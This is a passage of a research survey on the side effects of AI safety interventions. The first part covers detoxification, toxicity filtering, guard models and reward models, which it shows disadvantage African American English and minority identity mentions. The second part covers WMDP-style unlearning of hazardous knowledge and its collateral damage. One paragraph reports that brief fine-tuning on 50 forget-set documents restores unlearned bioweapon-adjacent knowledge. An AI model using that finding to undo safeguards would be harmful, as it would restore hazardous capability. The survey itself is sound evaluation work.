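In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continues the text it is given. All four methods used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had labeled as toxic or non-toxic.

- *DAPT* trains the model further on non-toxic comments, so that it forgets toxic language.
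- *PPLM* trains a toxicity classifier on the model's internal activations. While the model writes, PPLM repeatedly adjusts those activations to lower the classifier's score.
- *GeDi* combines the model's next-word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model trained on non-toxic text. A setting called $\omega$ controls the strength.
- *Output filtering* generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

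The researchers measured perplexity on three sets of non-toxic tweets. The first contained tweets in African American English (AAE), and the second contained versions of the same tweets in White-Aligned English (WAE), which kept the meaning constant. The third contained 1,000 tweets that mention a minority identity with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Perplexity rose on all three sets, but more on AAE and identity mentions than on WAE. With PPLM, for example, it grew by a factor of 2.1 on WAE and 4.3 on identity mentions. These are increases in loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) of 0.74 and 1.46, so by this measure the damage to identity mentions was about twice as large.

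Stronger detoxification widened the perplexity gap between AAE and WAE. The original GPT-2 had about three times as high a perplexity on AAE as on WAE. When the researchers turned up $\omega$ in GeDi, the ratio rose to almost 400. Nobody would deploy a model in that state, but the gap also grew with the other methods.

Perplexity cannot measure the effect of output filtering, because the filter acts only after the model has written its text. The researchers also tested all four methods with crowd workers. They gave the models the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 WAE tweets, and the workers compared the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. Ratings for topic, fluency and style were consistently lower with AAE prompts. Workers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often with AAE prompts as with WAE prompts. These ratings reflect what a user would notice better than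 perplexity does, although the test was small and the workers may not have known AAE well.

### Filtering the training data

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, also trained models from scratch on filtered data, so their experiment is closer to today's training-data filtering. They used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, to score each page in C4, a large collection of web pages. The score, from 0 to 1, estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. They then trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on all of C4 and three more on the pages that scored below a threshold. LAMBADA, in the last column, tests whether a model can use context from far back in a passage.

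| Threshold | Pages kept | Loss on the least toxic pages | Loss on the most toxic pages | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |

A developer who tested only on the least toxic pages could have discarded 43 percent of the corpus and reported almost no damage.

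The researchers then tested the models on tweets. The unfiltered model already had a much higher loss on AAE than on WAE, 5.53 against 4.77. To keep this gap out of the result, they looked at how far each filtered model's loss had moved from the unfiltered model's on the same tweets. If $A$ is the filtered model, $B$ the unfiltered one and $L$ the loss, the extra damage to AAE is

$$D = \bigl[L_A(\text{AAE}) - L_B(\text{AAE})\bigr] - \bigl[L_A(\text{WAE}) - L_B(\text{WAE})\bigr]$$

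The starting gap of 0.76 cancels out. $D$ was positive: filtering raised the loss on both dialects, but more on AAE.

The same method showed that filtering can create gaps where none existed. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had nearly the same loss for women (3.414) and men (3.412), but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. The unfiltered model also had a lower loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on those about European Americans (3.68), yet filtering worsened performance most on the sentences about Hispanic Americans. Testing the unfiltered model for weak spots would therefore not have identified every group that the filter harmed.

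Human raters judged how comprehensible, grammatical and consistent the models' writing was, and no method changed any of these ratings by more than 4 percent. But the prompts for this test came from general English web text, so the ratings don't show whether quality fell for someone writing in AAE.

### From biased labels to a weaker model

Both groups describe a chain of causes that starts with the labeling of toxic text. According to Xu and colleagues, crowd workers often don't know AAE and mistake it for rudeness. Identity words become associated with toxicity because many toxic comments attack minorities and therefore name them. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat both the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity. Filtering the training data with this classifier then reduces the model's exposure to AAE, while using it to steer the model actively pushes the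 model away from the dialect.

There is good evidence that the classifier contributes to this. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective scored 27.9 percent of AAE tweets and 15.4 percent of WAE tweets above 0.5. These figures alone don't prove bias, because the AAE tweets could have been ruder. The researchers therefore had the unfiltered model continue tweets in both dialects. Perspective rated at least one continuation toxic for 72 percent of AAE prompts and 59 percent of WAE prompts, but human raters gave the continuations almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 for AAE and 0.10 for WAE on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters scored only 100 continuations per dialect, and the evidence about tweets by people is indirect because the model wrote the continuations.

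As filtering gets stricter, the classifier's mistakes can make up a larger share of the outputs it flags. Among the unfiltered model's outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, 4.1 percent contained the word "gay". After the strictest filtering, the share was 30.2 percent. One of the researchers read 50 of these outputs and considered a third of them harmless and another third unclear. If a developer keeps filtering until the automatic score reaches zero, much of the later improvement in the score may come from removing harmless text about gay people.

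Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what a much cruder filter had removed from C4. The creators of C4 had dropped every page containing any word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. The researchers rebuilt the corpus without this step and used a statistical model to estimate each page's dialect. The blocklist had removed 42 percent of pages in AAE and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in WAE. AAE made up 0.07 percent of the pages that remained.

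Much of the discarded text was not the kind the blocklist was meant to remove. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22 percent of those with "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

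A later count gives a similar result for AAE. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, found 447,032 AAE pages in C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a drop of 37 percent. They also had three native speakers read more than a thousand of the pages that the dialect model had labeled as AAE. The speakers saw features of AAE in only 23 to 45 percent of them, depending on the model's confidence, and the share was lowest where the model was most confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names such as Lil Wayne. The blocklist may therefore have removed fewer real AAE pages than the raw counts suggest, and its removal rate for real AAE could be higher or lower than 42 percent.

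No experiment traces the blocklist's effect from the training data to the trained model. Dodge and colleagues did not train models with and without the blocklist. The model that Welbl and colleagues call unfiltered was trained on a version of C4 that already excluded blocklisted pages, so their results show only the effect of a second filter. The blocklist may account for some of the starting gap of 0.76.

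### Tests by subject and by source

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, varied toxicity filtering more systematically, training 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered at five thresholds, this time without the blocklist. They then compared the models' question answering by subject. The strictest filter kept 61 percent of the data and lowered the average score by 2.7 percent. Scores fell 4.4 percent on questions from web text, 2.5 percent on biomedical questions and only 0.3 percent on academic ones. They did not test dialects.

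The researchers point out that the filtered models may have done worse simply because they had less data. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because removing the most toxic 5 percent of documents lowered the average by 0.7 percent, while removing the *least* toxic 8 percent raised it by 1.7 percent. Toxic pages seem to have contained something useful, perhaps because the classifier also gives high toxicity scores to books, which tend to be well written but contain strong language and sex.

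*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a test suite that makes it easy to check perplexity separately by domain. It covers 546 domains of English text and code, from academic fields to individual Reddit forums, and includes AAE tweets and WAE tweets as separate domains. Most domains have about 100,000 tokens for validation and another 100,000 for testing. *Paloma* also holds constant details that can distort comparisons, such as the vocabulary and the order of the training data. Developers have used it to choose training data. For example, *Dolma* (2024) plots perplexity on the AAE and WAE tweets for different ways of formatting forum conversations.

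The dilution described earlier also affects *Paloma* if a developer reports only overall perplexity. AAE tweets make up about 0.6 percent of its tokens, so if perplexity on them doubled, overall perplexity would rise by about 0.4 percent.

Separate scores can reveal unexpected failures. A model that Magnusson and colleagues trained on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on one collection of physics and mathematics papers but 14 on another collection of academic papers. The first collection contained the papers' typesetting code, which C4's cleaning rules may have removed almost completely from the training data. High perplexity can therefore reflect formatting more than subject matter. Length also affects perplexity, since a short post gives the model little context to predict from.

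### What perplexity on tweets can show

The tweets used in the dialect experiments are short and full of unusual spellings, and a model can predict them badly but still answer their writers' questions well. The dialect labels are also uncertain. According to *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), the usual dialect model learned from 60 million tweets and inferred their dialect from where they were sent. Deas and colleagues also cite earlier work arguing that social media posts and transcripts may misrepresent how AAE speakers write to language models.

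The change from a baseline still isolates the effect of the filter, because the filtered and unfiltered models are tested on the same tweets, with the same spelling, length and labeling errors. These features can make the two models differ only if the filter has changed how the model handles them. Mislabeled tweets would tend to make the measured damage to AAE too small, because they mix in text on which the filter may not have worsened the model's performance. Xu and colleagues also used Perspective to select their non-toxic tweets. If Perspective wrongly flags AAE as toxic, their test set lacks the AAE posts that a toxicity filter would be most likely to penalize.

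That reply works well when $D$ is large but less well when it is small. If a filter raises every loss by 5 percent, the loss rises by 0.28 on AAE and 0.24 on WAE, so $D$ is 0.04 even though the filter treated both dialects alike. A developer should therefore report relative changes as well as absolute ones.

A small $D$ does not show that there is no harm, either. Welbl and colleagues prove this for output filtering. Suppose that a model writes a text $x$ of $n$ tokens with probability $p(x)$, and that a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ and otherwise makes the model try again. The new probability is at least $\varepsilon\,p(x)$, and taking logarithms gives

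$$L_{\text{filtered}}(x) \le L_{\text{original}}(x) - \frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

A filter that rejects AAE 99.9 percent of the time has $\varepsilon = 0.001$. It could raise the per-token loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.07, even though the system would almost never write in AAE.

None of these tests measures how useful a model is to someone who speaks AAE. A better comparison would use AAE questions that have correct answers, such as those in ReDial, a 2025 benchmark of about 1,200 reasoning problems that AAE speakers rewrote from standard English. A developer could run it on a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one, and score each dialect separately.

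### Guard models, reward models and current chatbots

The 2021 experiments used small models that only continued text, and developers now have other ways of controlling toxic output. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues for leaving toxic text in the training data. In its experiments, models trained on more posts from the forum 4chan were more toxic at first, but less toxic once the researchers steered their activations.

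Filtering is still common, though, and it still affects groups unevenly. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they found. The filters removed harmful text but also reduced the representation of vulnerable groups. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality and found that most were more likely to keep white mainstream English than AAE. In the 12 training corpora they examined, AAE usually made up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents.

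For guard models, which are safety classifiers that developers can add to a chatbot, the evidence here concerns mentions of identity and not dialect. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guard models and four training-data filters on sentences from the web. They flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people:

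| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These rates are far higher than a user would encounter, because the researchers calculated them on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The content of the sentences may also differ between groups. Llama Guard flagged 95.9 percent of the sentences that mention Central Americans, compared with 26.2 percent for other regions. But the blocklist, which flags only sentences containing a listed word, flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences that mention Central Americans. Llama Guard may have been responding to sexual content rather than to the region.

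Human judgments partly address this problem. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3 percent of those that a guard model flagged. This suggests many false positives, although the students applied their own judgment rather than the guard models' policies. Stranisci and colleagues had also deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

Reward models are another possible source of bias, because chatbots are trained to produce answers that these models score highly. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences 4 percent less often on AAE texts than on white mainstream English. The models also frequently gave AAE lower scores and steered conversations toward mainstream English, even when the prompt was in AAE.

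Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models, which tended to favor standard English in programming problems and AAE in logic and planning problems. All the differences were small. Reward models are also used to train for helpfulness and style, so even a clear bias would not be a side effect of safety training alone.

Current chatbots still do worse on African American English (AAE). Yang used a revised version of ReDial and found weaker reasoning on AAE questions in every model family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a related test on smaller models, AAE lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, more than random typing errors or translation into another language did. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gave six open models the start of a tweet in AAE, and all six assigned higher probability to a continuation in standard English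 than to one in AAE.

These gaps cannot simply count as collateral damage, because there is no version of the models without the safety intervention to compare them with. Some of the gap clearly existed before safety training. Yang measured the loss of nine *base models*, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as chatbots, and all nine had a higher loss on AAE, by 0.56 on average. But filters may already have removed AAE from their training data. Yang trained no models, so the study could not separate the effect of filtering from the general scarcity of AAE on the web.

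*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) comes close to comparing a model with and without safeguards. It put AAE questions to Llama 3.1 8B and to an "uncensored" version of it. The uncensored version was 1 percent less accurate, so the safeguards had not noticeably hurt the model's reasoning in AAE. Its explanations also scored 11 percent higher for ease of reading, and the researchers conclude that removing safeguards amplifies the difference between dialects. But this comparison used only AAE questions. Without the same test in standard English, we can't tell whether the uncensored version writes more simply for everyone.

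### Other dialects and languages

Much less is known about other dialects of English. The audit of C4 suggests that the blocklist affected Hispanic-aligned English almost as much as AAE. Yang also examined how language models tokenize text that a program had converted into five dialects. Appalachian and Chicano English took more tokens than standard English, as AAE did, while Indian and Singaporean English took fewer. More tokens mean higher costs for the user, but the difference in token counts comes from the models' vocabulary, not from a safety intervention.

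Researchers have begun to test guard models in languages other than English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) compares their performance across African languages and varies whether the safety policy and the conversation are in the local language. *AfriGuard* (2026) covers ten African languages, with safe and unsafe prompts based on situations from the countries where people speak them. It gives guard models such as Llama Guard the same prompts in the original language and in English translation, which helps to separate errors caused by the language from those caused by an unfamiliar situation. The safe prompts can reveal false positives, but neither benchmark measures how filtering the training data affects a model's ability in these languages. Measuring that would require two otherwise identical models, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Welbl and colleagues made this kind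 of comparison, but only with English models and tests.

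## Experiments on unlearning hazardous knowledge

Unlearning is easier to test than training-data filtering because it doesn't require training a matched model for comparison. But most researchers have relied on the same few sets of questions, which contain little of the content that unlearning is most likely to damage.

### The WMDP questions and the MMLU check

Researchers usually test the unlearning of hazardous knowledge on both WMDP, which includes 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on computer security, and MMLU. A perfect result would be 25 percent on WMDP, the same as guessing, and an unchanged score on MMLU. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is typical. It uses the WMDP biology questions and part of MMLU to test an unlearning method that suppresses selected features inside the model.

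By this standard, RMU did well. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that MMLU accuracy for Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 58.1 to 57.1 percent, and its MT-Bench score fell by 0.23 points. CUT, an earlier version of the method, lowered MMLU accuracy from 72.9 to 69.0 percent on Yi-34B, the larger of the two models tested. The Center for AI Safety nevertheless described MMLU accuracy after CUT as "nearly untouched" when it announced *The WMDP Benchmark*.

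The developers also measured accuracy on individual MMLU subjects. RMU preserved accuracy in college biology and college computer science but greatly lowered it in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set. The developers attributed this lack of precision to the retain set, which consisted of Wikipedia text.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) gives exact counts for a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. It tests twelve unlearning methods on the model, including RMU and a later variant, Adaptive-RMU. The table shows the number of correct answers. One method, ATU, left the model practically unchanged, so its column approximates the original model's results.

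| MMLU subject | ATU (almost no change) | RMU | Adaptive-RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology (144 questions) | 111 | 107 | 102 |
| Virology (166 questions) | 88 | 81 | 52 |
| Computer security (100 questions) | 82 | 58 | 32 |
| All of MMLU | 66.1% | 64.3% | 60.4% |

After RMU, the model answered 24 fewer computer security questions correctly. That drop is almost four standard errors even without pairing, but it lowers the MMLU average by only 0.17 points. The model also answered seven fewer virology questions correctly, which could be due to chance, so RMU's effect on that subject seems to depend on the model. Adaptive-RMU reduced accuracy in both subjects most of the way to random guessing, but a reader who saw only the overall score of 60.4 percent would have no reason to suspect this.

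Scores by subject are therefore quite informative, and anyone who runs MMLU already has them. But MMLU has only 266 questions in these two subjects, all multiple choice.

### Questions built from the forget set

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) asked the models for written answers instead. They tested four unlearning methods on models with 7 billion parameters.

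Three of the methods trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to forget 50 harmful examples about drugs, weapons and banned substances, taken from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. LLMU combines gradient ascent on these examples with training on irrelevant answers to the same prompts. GAKL also uses gradient ascent but keeps the model's word probabilities on retained text close to the original ones. NPOGD teaches the model to avoid the harmful answers while continuing to train it on retained text. For the fourth method, RMU, the researchers used the edited Zephyr-7B that the WMDP developers had released, and drew 200 samples from the WMDP biology papers to represent RMU's forget set.

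To test adjacent content, they had a language model pick four or five keywords from each forgotten example and write harmless questions about them. If the example explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, the question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then removed invalid questions and any whose answer might draw on the forget set. This left 161 questions for the first three methods and 105 for RMU. GPT-4o mini also graded the answers from 1 to 10, where a 1 typically meant an incomplete answer or gibberish.

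Before unlearning, none of the models' answers to these questions received a 1. The table shows the results after unlearning, next to the same models' scores on standard benchmarks. ARC-easy contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Method | Adjacent questions graded 1 | Searched questions graded 1 | MT-Bench | ARC-easy (%) | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
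|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 6.70 → 5.08 | 79.9 → 69.2 | 53.5 → 51.2 | 56.0 → 60.7 |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 6.70 → 5.49 | 79.9 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 51.6 | 56.0 → 58.1 |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 6.70 → 6.04 | 79.9 → 77.0 | 53.5 → 53.6 | 56.0 → 57.5 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 7.26 → 6.96 | 81.3 → 81.2 | 58.5 → 57.4 | 55.3 → 55.3 |

GAKL led to extremely poor answers on 75.2 percent of the adjacent questions, compared with 32 to 46 percent for the other methods. RMU's results differed most between the two kinds of test. Almost half of its answers to adjacent questions were extremely poor, but no multiple-choice benchmark score changed by more than 1.1 points.

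The standard benchmarks did show some of the damage from the other three. LLMU lost 1.6 points on MT-Bench and more than 10 on ARC-easy. MT-Bench, which also requires written answers, showed the damage much more clearly than MMLU did. MMLU may therefore miss some damage because of its format, not only because of its choice of subjects.

Ko and colleagues did not select the adjacent questions based on whether models failed them, so these percentages are reasonable estimates for questions of this kind. But a language model wrote the questions from keywords, and real users may ask different ones. RMU's figure is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction because it is based on 105 questions.

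### A search for failures

The third column of the table comes from a very different procedure. Ko and colleagues trained another language model, Llama-2-7B, to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives a reward for each attempt. For a question $q$ and the unlearned model's response $r$, the main part of the reward was

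$$J(q, r) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } q \text{ is not a valid question} \\ 10 & \text{if } q \text{ is valid and } r \text{ is gibberish} \\ c(q, r) & \text{otherwise, from 0 to 9, higher for worse answers} \end{cases}$$

The question writer also earned rewards for variety, so that it would not keep repeating one successful question. The researchers collected the questions that scored the full 10 during this training, between 1,334 and 1,938 for each method. After removing invalid questions, overlaps with the forget set and near duplicates, they tested the models on the remaining questions, 75 for RMU and 300 or 350 for each other method.

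A failure rate of 98.7 percent is expected from such a set, since every question in it had already produced gibberish once. Suppose a model fails on one harmless question in a thousand, and always on the same ones. A search through 100,000 questions would find about 100 failures, and retesting those 100 would give a failure rate of 100 percent. The user would still get a proper answer 99.9 percent of the time. The failure rates on searched questions also do not provide a fair ranking of the methods, because the search produced different questions for each method.

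The search helps find where a model fails. The RMU model failed mostly on questions about virology, vaccines, diagnostics and related research. When asked how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry, it produced a string of disconnected words. Models trained with the other three methods also failed on questions about food, history, education and entertainment. The GAKL model kept repeating the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. A test of only adjacent subjects would have caught RMU's failures but missed many of the others. The tests on Wikipedia passages similarly found that gradient ascent damaged unrelated subjects.

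Some of the damage depends on how the researchers did the unlearning. In the main experiments, they trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, a common way to save computation. When they repeated LLMU on all parameters with a lower learning rate, 24 percent of the adjacent answers received a 1, down from 38.5 percent, and the MT-Bench score barely changed. The standard deviation across their three runs was about 2 points on the 10-point scale, so a single run could be well off in either direction. Two other AI judges gave very similar grades to the same answers.

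### Scoring a model on its own retain set

The only clear improvements in the table are on TruthfulQA, and the three methods that improved had all trained on its 817 questions as their retain set during unlearning. Following the original study of LLMU, the researchers then reported performance on TruthfulQA as a measure of preserved knowledge. RMU, which used Wikipedia text as its retain set, had the same TruthfulQA score before and after unlearning.

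A score on the retain set mainly shows that the training worked on the examples it used. The GAKL model gained 2.1 points on TruthfulQA while three quarters of its answers to adjacent questions became useless. This fits the result Dolgova and Stich proved for random labels. A developer who wants to use one dataset for both training and evaluation could train on half and test on the other half, but the test half would still resemble the training half and be unrelated to the neighbors of the forget set.

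### Stronger unlearning and attempts at repair

The damage depends heavily on how far the unlearning goes. Ko and colleagues recorded the share of harmful responses to the forgotten prompts at three points during a run of LLMU:

| Training step | Harmful responses | Average grade on adjacent questions | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| 600 | 4% | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| 740 | 0% | 3.4 | 5.1 |

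Reducing the rate from 54 to 4 percent barely lowered grades on the adjacent questions, but reducing it from 4 percent to zero halved the average grade. With 50 forgotten examples, 4 percent is two responses. A developer may well accept that loss to remove those two responses if they explain how to build a weapon, but deciding requires knowing how large the loss is, and MT-Bench alone would make it look smaller.

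The researchers also tried to repair the LLMU model by training it on the questions it had failed. One version of this training raised the average adjacent grade from 3.5 to 7.2, close to the original 7.3, but the share of harmful responses rose from 0 to 90 percent. Another version raised the grade to 7.5 with 10 percent harmful responses, which looks like a better compromise, although a new search still found many failures.

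They had more success when they started again from the original model and put 100 of the 161 adjacent questions into the retain set, along with 600 questions from the search. After unlearning, the average adjacent grade was 6.1 instead of 3.5, and no harmful responses remained. The published averages for all 161 questions and for the 100 used in training imply that the 61 unused ones also improved, from about 3.5 to 6.2, so the gain doesn't come only from scoring on the retain set. Retaining some adjacent questions seems to have protected the others. After two more rounds with new questions from the search, the averages fell to 2.4 and 4.7. Separate runs of the same method can differ so much that it's hard to tell whether the new questions caused the drop or the first round was lucky.

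Ataee and Triantafillou similarly found that repairing the collateral damage from RMU on Llama-3.1-8B also restored hazardous knowledge. They briefly trained the unlearned model on 50 documents from the forget set. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 33 to 69 percent, just below the original 70, and accuracy on their adjacent questions returned to its original level in both biology and computer security. RMU had apparently made both kinds of knowledge hard to reach without deleting either. Ordinary users still face the collateral damage because they can't retrain the model. The safety gained in return is fragile wherever someone is able to retrain it.

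### Changes inside the model

The main purpose of TRIAGE is to look for damage in the model's parameters as well as in its answers. It compares three kinds of text. For WMDP, the *forget* text covers the hazardous subjects, the *adjacent* text covers harmless biology and computing, and the *generic* text comes from Wikipedia. For each parameter $\theta_i$ and each body of text $C$, the researchers compute how sensitive the model's prediction error $L$ is to that parameter:

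$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

They then compare the sensitivities of the original model $\theta$ with those of the unlearned model $\theta'$:

$$\text{shift}(C) = \frac{\lVert F(C;\theta) - F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert F(C;\theta)\rVert} \times 100\%$$

A well-targeted method should produce a large shift on the forget text and small shifts on the other two. The table gives results for three methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer one response over another. The last two columns show how much of its original accuracy the model lost on multiple-choice questions. Questions on the forgotten subjects come from WMDP, and those on adjacent subjects come from MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security sections.

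| Method | Shift, forget text | Shift, adjacent text | Shift, generic text | Accuracy lost, forgotten | Accuracy lost, adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 55.1% | 57.4% |

For both RMU and DPO, a comparison on Wikipedia text would have shown almost no shift, while the shift on adjacent text was about as large as on the forget text, or larger. This is good evidence that the choice of text matters, but much weaker evidence that users lose anything. DPO had by far the largest shift on adjacent text but the smallest loss of accuracy there. Gradient ascent had less than half of DPO's shift, yet the model could do little better than guess. Across all twelve methods, the gap between forget and adjacent text in shift was practically uncorrelated with the gap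 in loss of accuracy ($r = -0.13$).

Sensitivity measures how a model would react to further changes in its parameters, while a user sees only its current answers, so either can change a lot while the other barely changes. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and unlearning lowers this to 0.8. The squared gradient with respect to that answer's score is $(1-p)^2$, so it quadruples, from 0.01 to 0.04, but the model still picks the right answer. If the probability instead falls from 0.05 to 0.001, the squared gradient rises only from 0.90 to just under 1, although the right answer has become fifty times less likely.

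DPO still did substantial harm, which the low figure of 6.6 percent probably misses because it comes from multiple-choice tests. Ataee and Triantafillou also measured perplexity. Neither RMU nor DPO changed it on generic text, but on adjacent text RMU raised it about a hundredfold and DPO by a factor of roughly $10^{28}$. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in its vocabulary would have a perplexity of around 130,000, so the DPO model must have assigned almost no probability to the actual words of harmless biology or computing texts. Such a model may still choose correctly among four given options but be unable to write a sensible paragraph on the subject.

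DPO also removed little hazardous knowledge by the multiple-choice measure. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell only from 70 to 64 percent, so the small loss on adjacent questions is weak evidence that DPO unlearns selectively.

The accuracy figures are rough. All the reported scores on adjacent questions are multiples of 2.5 points for biology and 5 points for computer security, which suggests sets of only 40 and 20 questions. On the full MMLU subjects, with the almost unchanged ATU model as the baseline, RMU's loss is about 19 percent and DPO's is about 9 percent. RMU still does worse, but by much less than in the published comparison.

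### Harmless questions that mention a forgotten subject

People's questions rarely stay within one subject. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark that tests how models respond when a prompt combines a harmless request with material they were trained to forget. It extends four existing unlearning benchmarks, including WMDP.

In one test, they followed a question from the forget set, such as one about cloning norovirus, with an unrelated harmless one, such as one about Euler's theorem. They measured what share of the words in the original model's answer to the harmless question reappeared, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. Across five unlearning methods on WMDP, the share was 19 to 33 percent when the harmless question was asked alone and 3 to 10 percent when it followed a hazardous one.

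The drop is large, but the comparison lacks a baseline. The researchers don't report how the original model scores on the joined questions, and it would not score 100 percent either. In the example with Euler's theorem, the original model stated the theorem quite differently when the norovirus question came first, so some of the drop must come from joining the questions and not from unlearning. The researchers do report perplexity, which rose by a factor of 1.5 for the original model's answers when the questions were joined, compared with 2.0 to 5.3 for the unlearned models. The larger increase suggests real damage, although the joined answers also include the reply to the hazardous question, which is supposed to be poor.

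Their other test is cleaner. They took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with a term that is common in the forget set. For instance, in an abstract algebra question about the degree of a field extension, they replaced one of the four numbers with "Mpro", the name of a coronavirus enzyme. The right answer stays the same, and the question should if anything become easier, because one option is now obviously wrong.

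With gradient ascent, SCRUB and two versions of NPO, accuracy changed by less than 2 points, and it rose with three of the four. With RMU, it fell from 61.0 to 49.7 percent. This drop, with a single irrelevant word added, was about ten times the drop measured on MMLU without the word. Since RMU scrambles the model's activations on forget text, a typical forget term may disturb the activations on everything that follows.

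In practice, unlearning could cause problems for users when a long document mentions a forgotten subject in passing. For example, a doctor might paste in a patient's history that includes an old infection and then ask about something else. BLUR does not contain requests like that. The harmless questions it joins to WMDP questions were deliberately written to be unrelated to biological or chemical security. BLUR therefore tests whether forgotten terms disrupt unrelated tasks. Checking whether the model still knows harmless virology requires a separate test, such as the one by Ko and colleagues.

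### Which losses are intended

Unlearning hazardous knowledge is meant to remove some adjacent knowledge too. The Center for AI Safety sorts knowledge into red, yellow and green according to how hazardous it is. The questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* are all yellow, which means they are close to dangerous knowledge or a component of it, because publishing red questions would itself be dangerous. Unlearning aims to remove red knowledge by removing the yellow, while keeping as much of the green as possible. *The WMDP Benchmark* tests this with 122 biology questions judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions both before and after RMU, so removing the yellow knowledge also removed the red.

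The yellow category includes knowledge with legitimate uses, such as research on viral vectors, which matters for gene therapy. *The WMDP Benchmark* acknowledges this but includes the subject on the grounds that the general public would gain little from it and that wide access could do harm. For chemistry, by contrast, the developers wrote questions to measure hazardous knowledge but did not try to make the model unlearn it, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

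They propose *structured access* to help the specialists who lose out. The public gets the unlearned model, and approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, get the original. This would remove much of the harm if it worked smoothly, but the developer first has to verify people's identities and intentions, and a student or an independent researcher may never get through verification. If a developer publishes only the unlearned model for anyone to download, there is no original to apply for.

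This defense probably covers part of the measured loss in computer security, where the knowledge needed to defend a system overlaps with the knowledge needed to attack it. It doesn't cover the failures that Ko and colleagues found. They excluded every question whose answer might draw on the forget set, and the RMU model still gave useless answers to almost half of the remaining adjacent questions. Nobody wanted that model to forget how virology relates to medicine, or the other models to forget which mushrooms are edible.

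The exclusion rule may make the damage to biologists look too small. The filter removed about 90 percent of the candidate questions for RMU, partly because the forget set consists of ordinary biomedical papers with a lot of harmless content. Under this rule, failing to answer a question does not count as collateral damage if one of those papers contains the answer, even if the answer is of no use to a terrorist.

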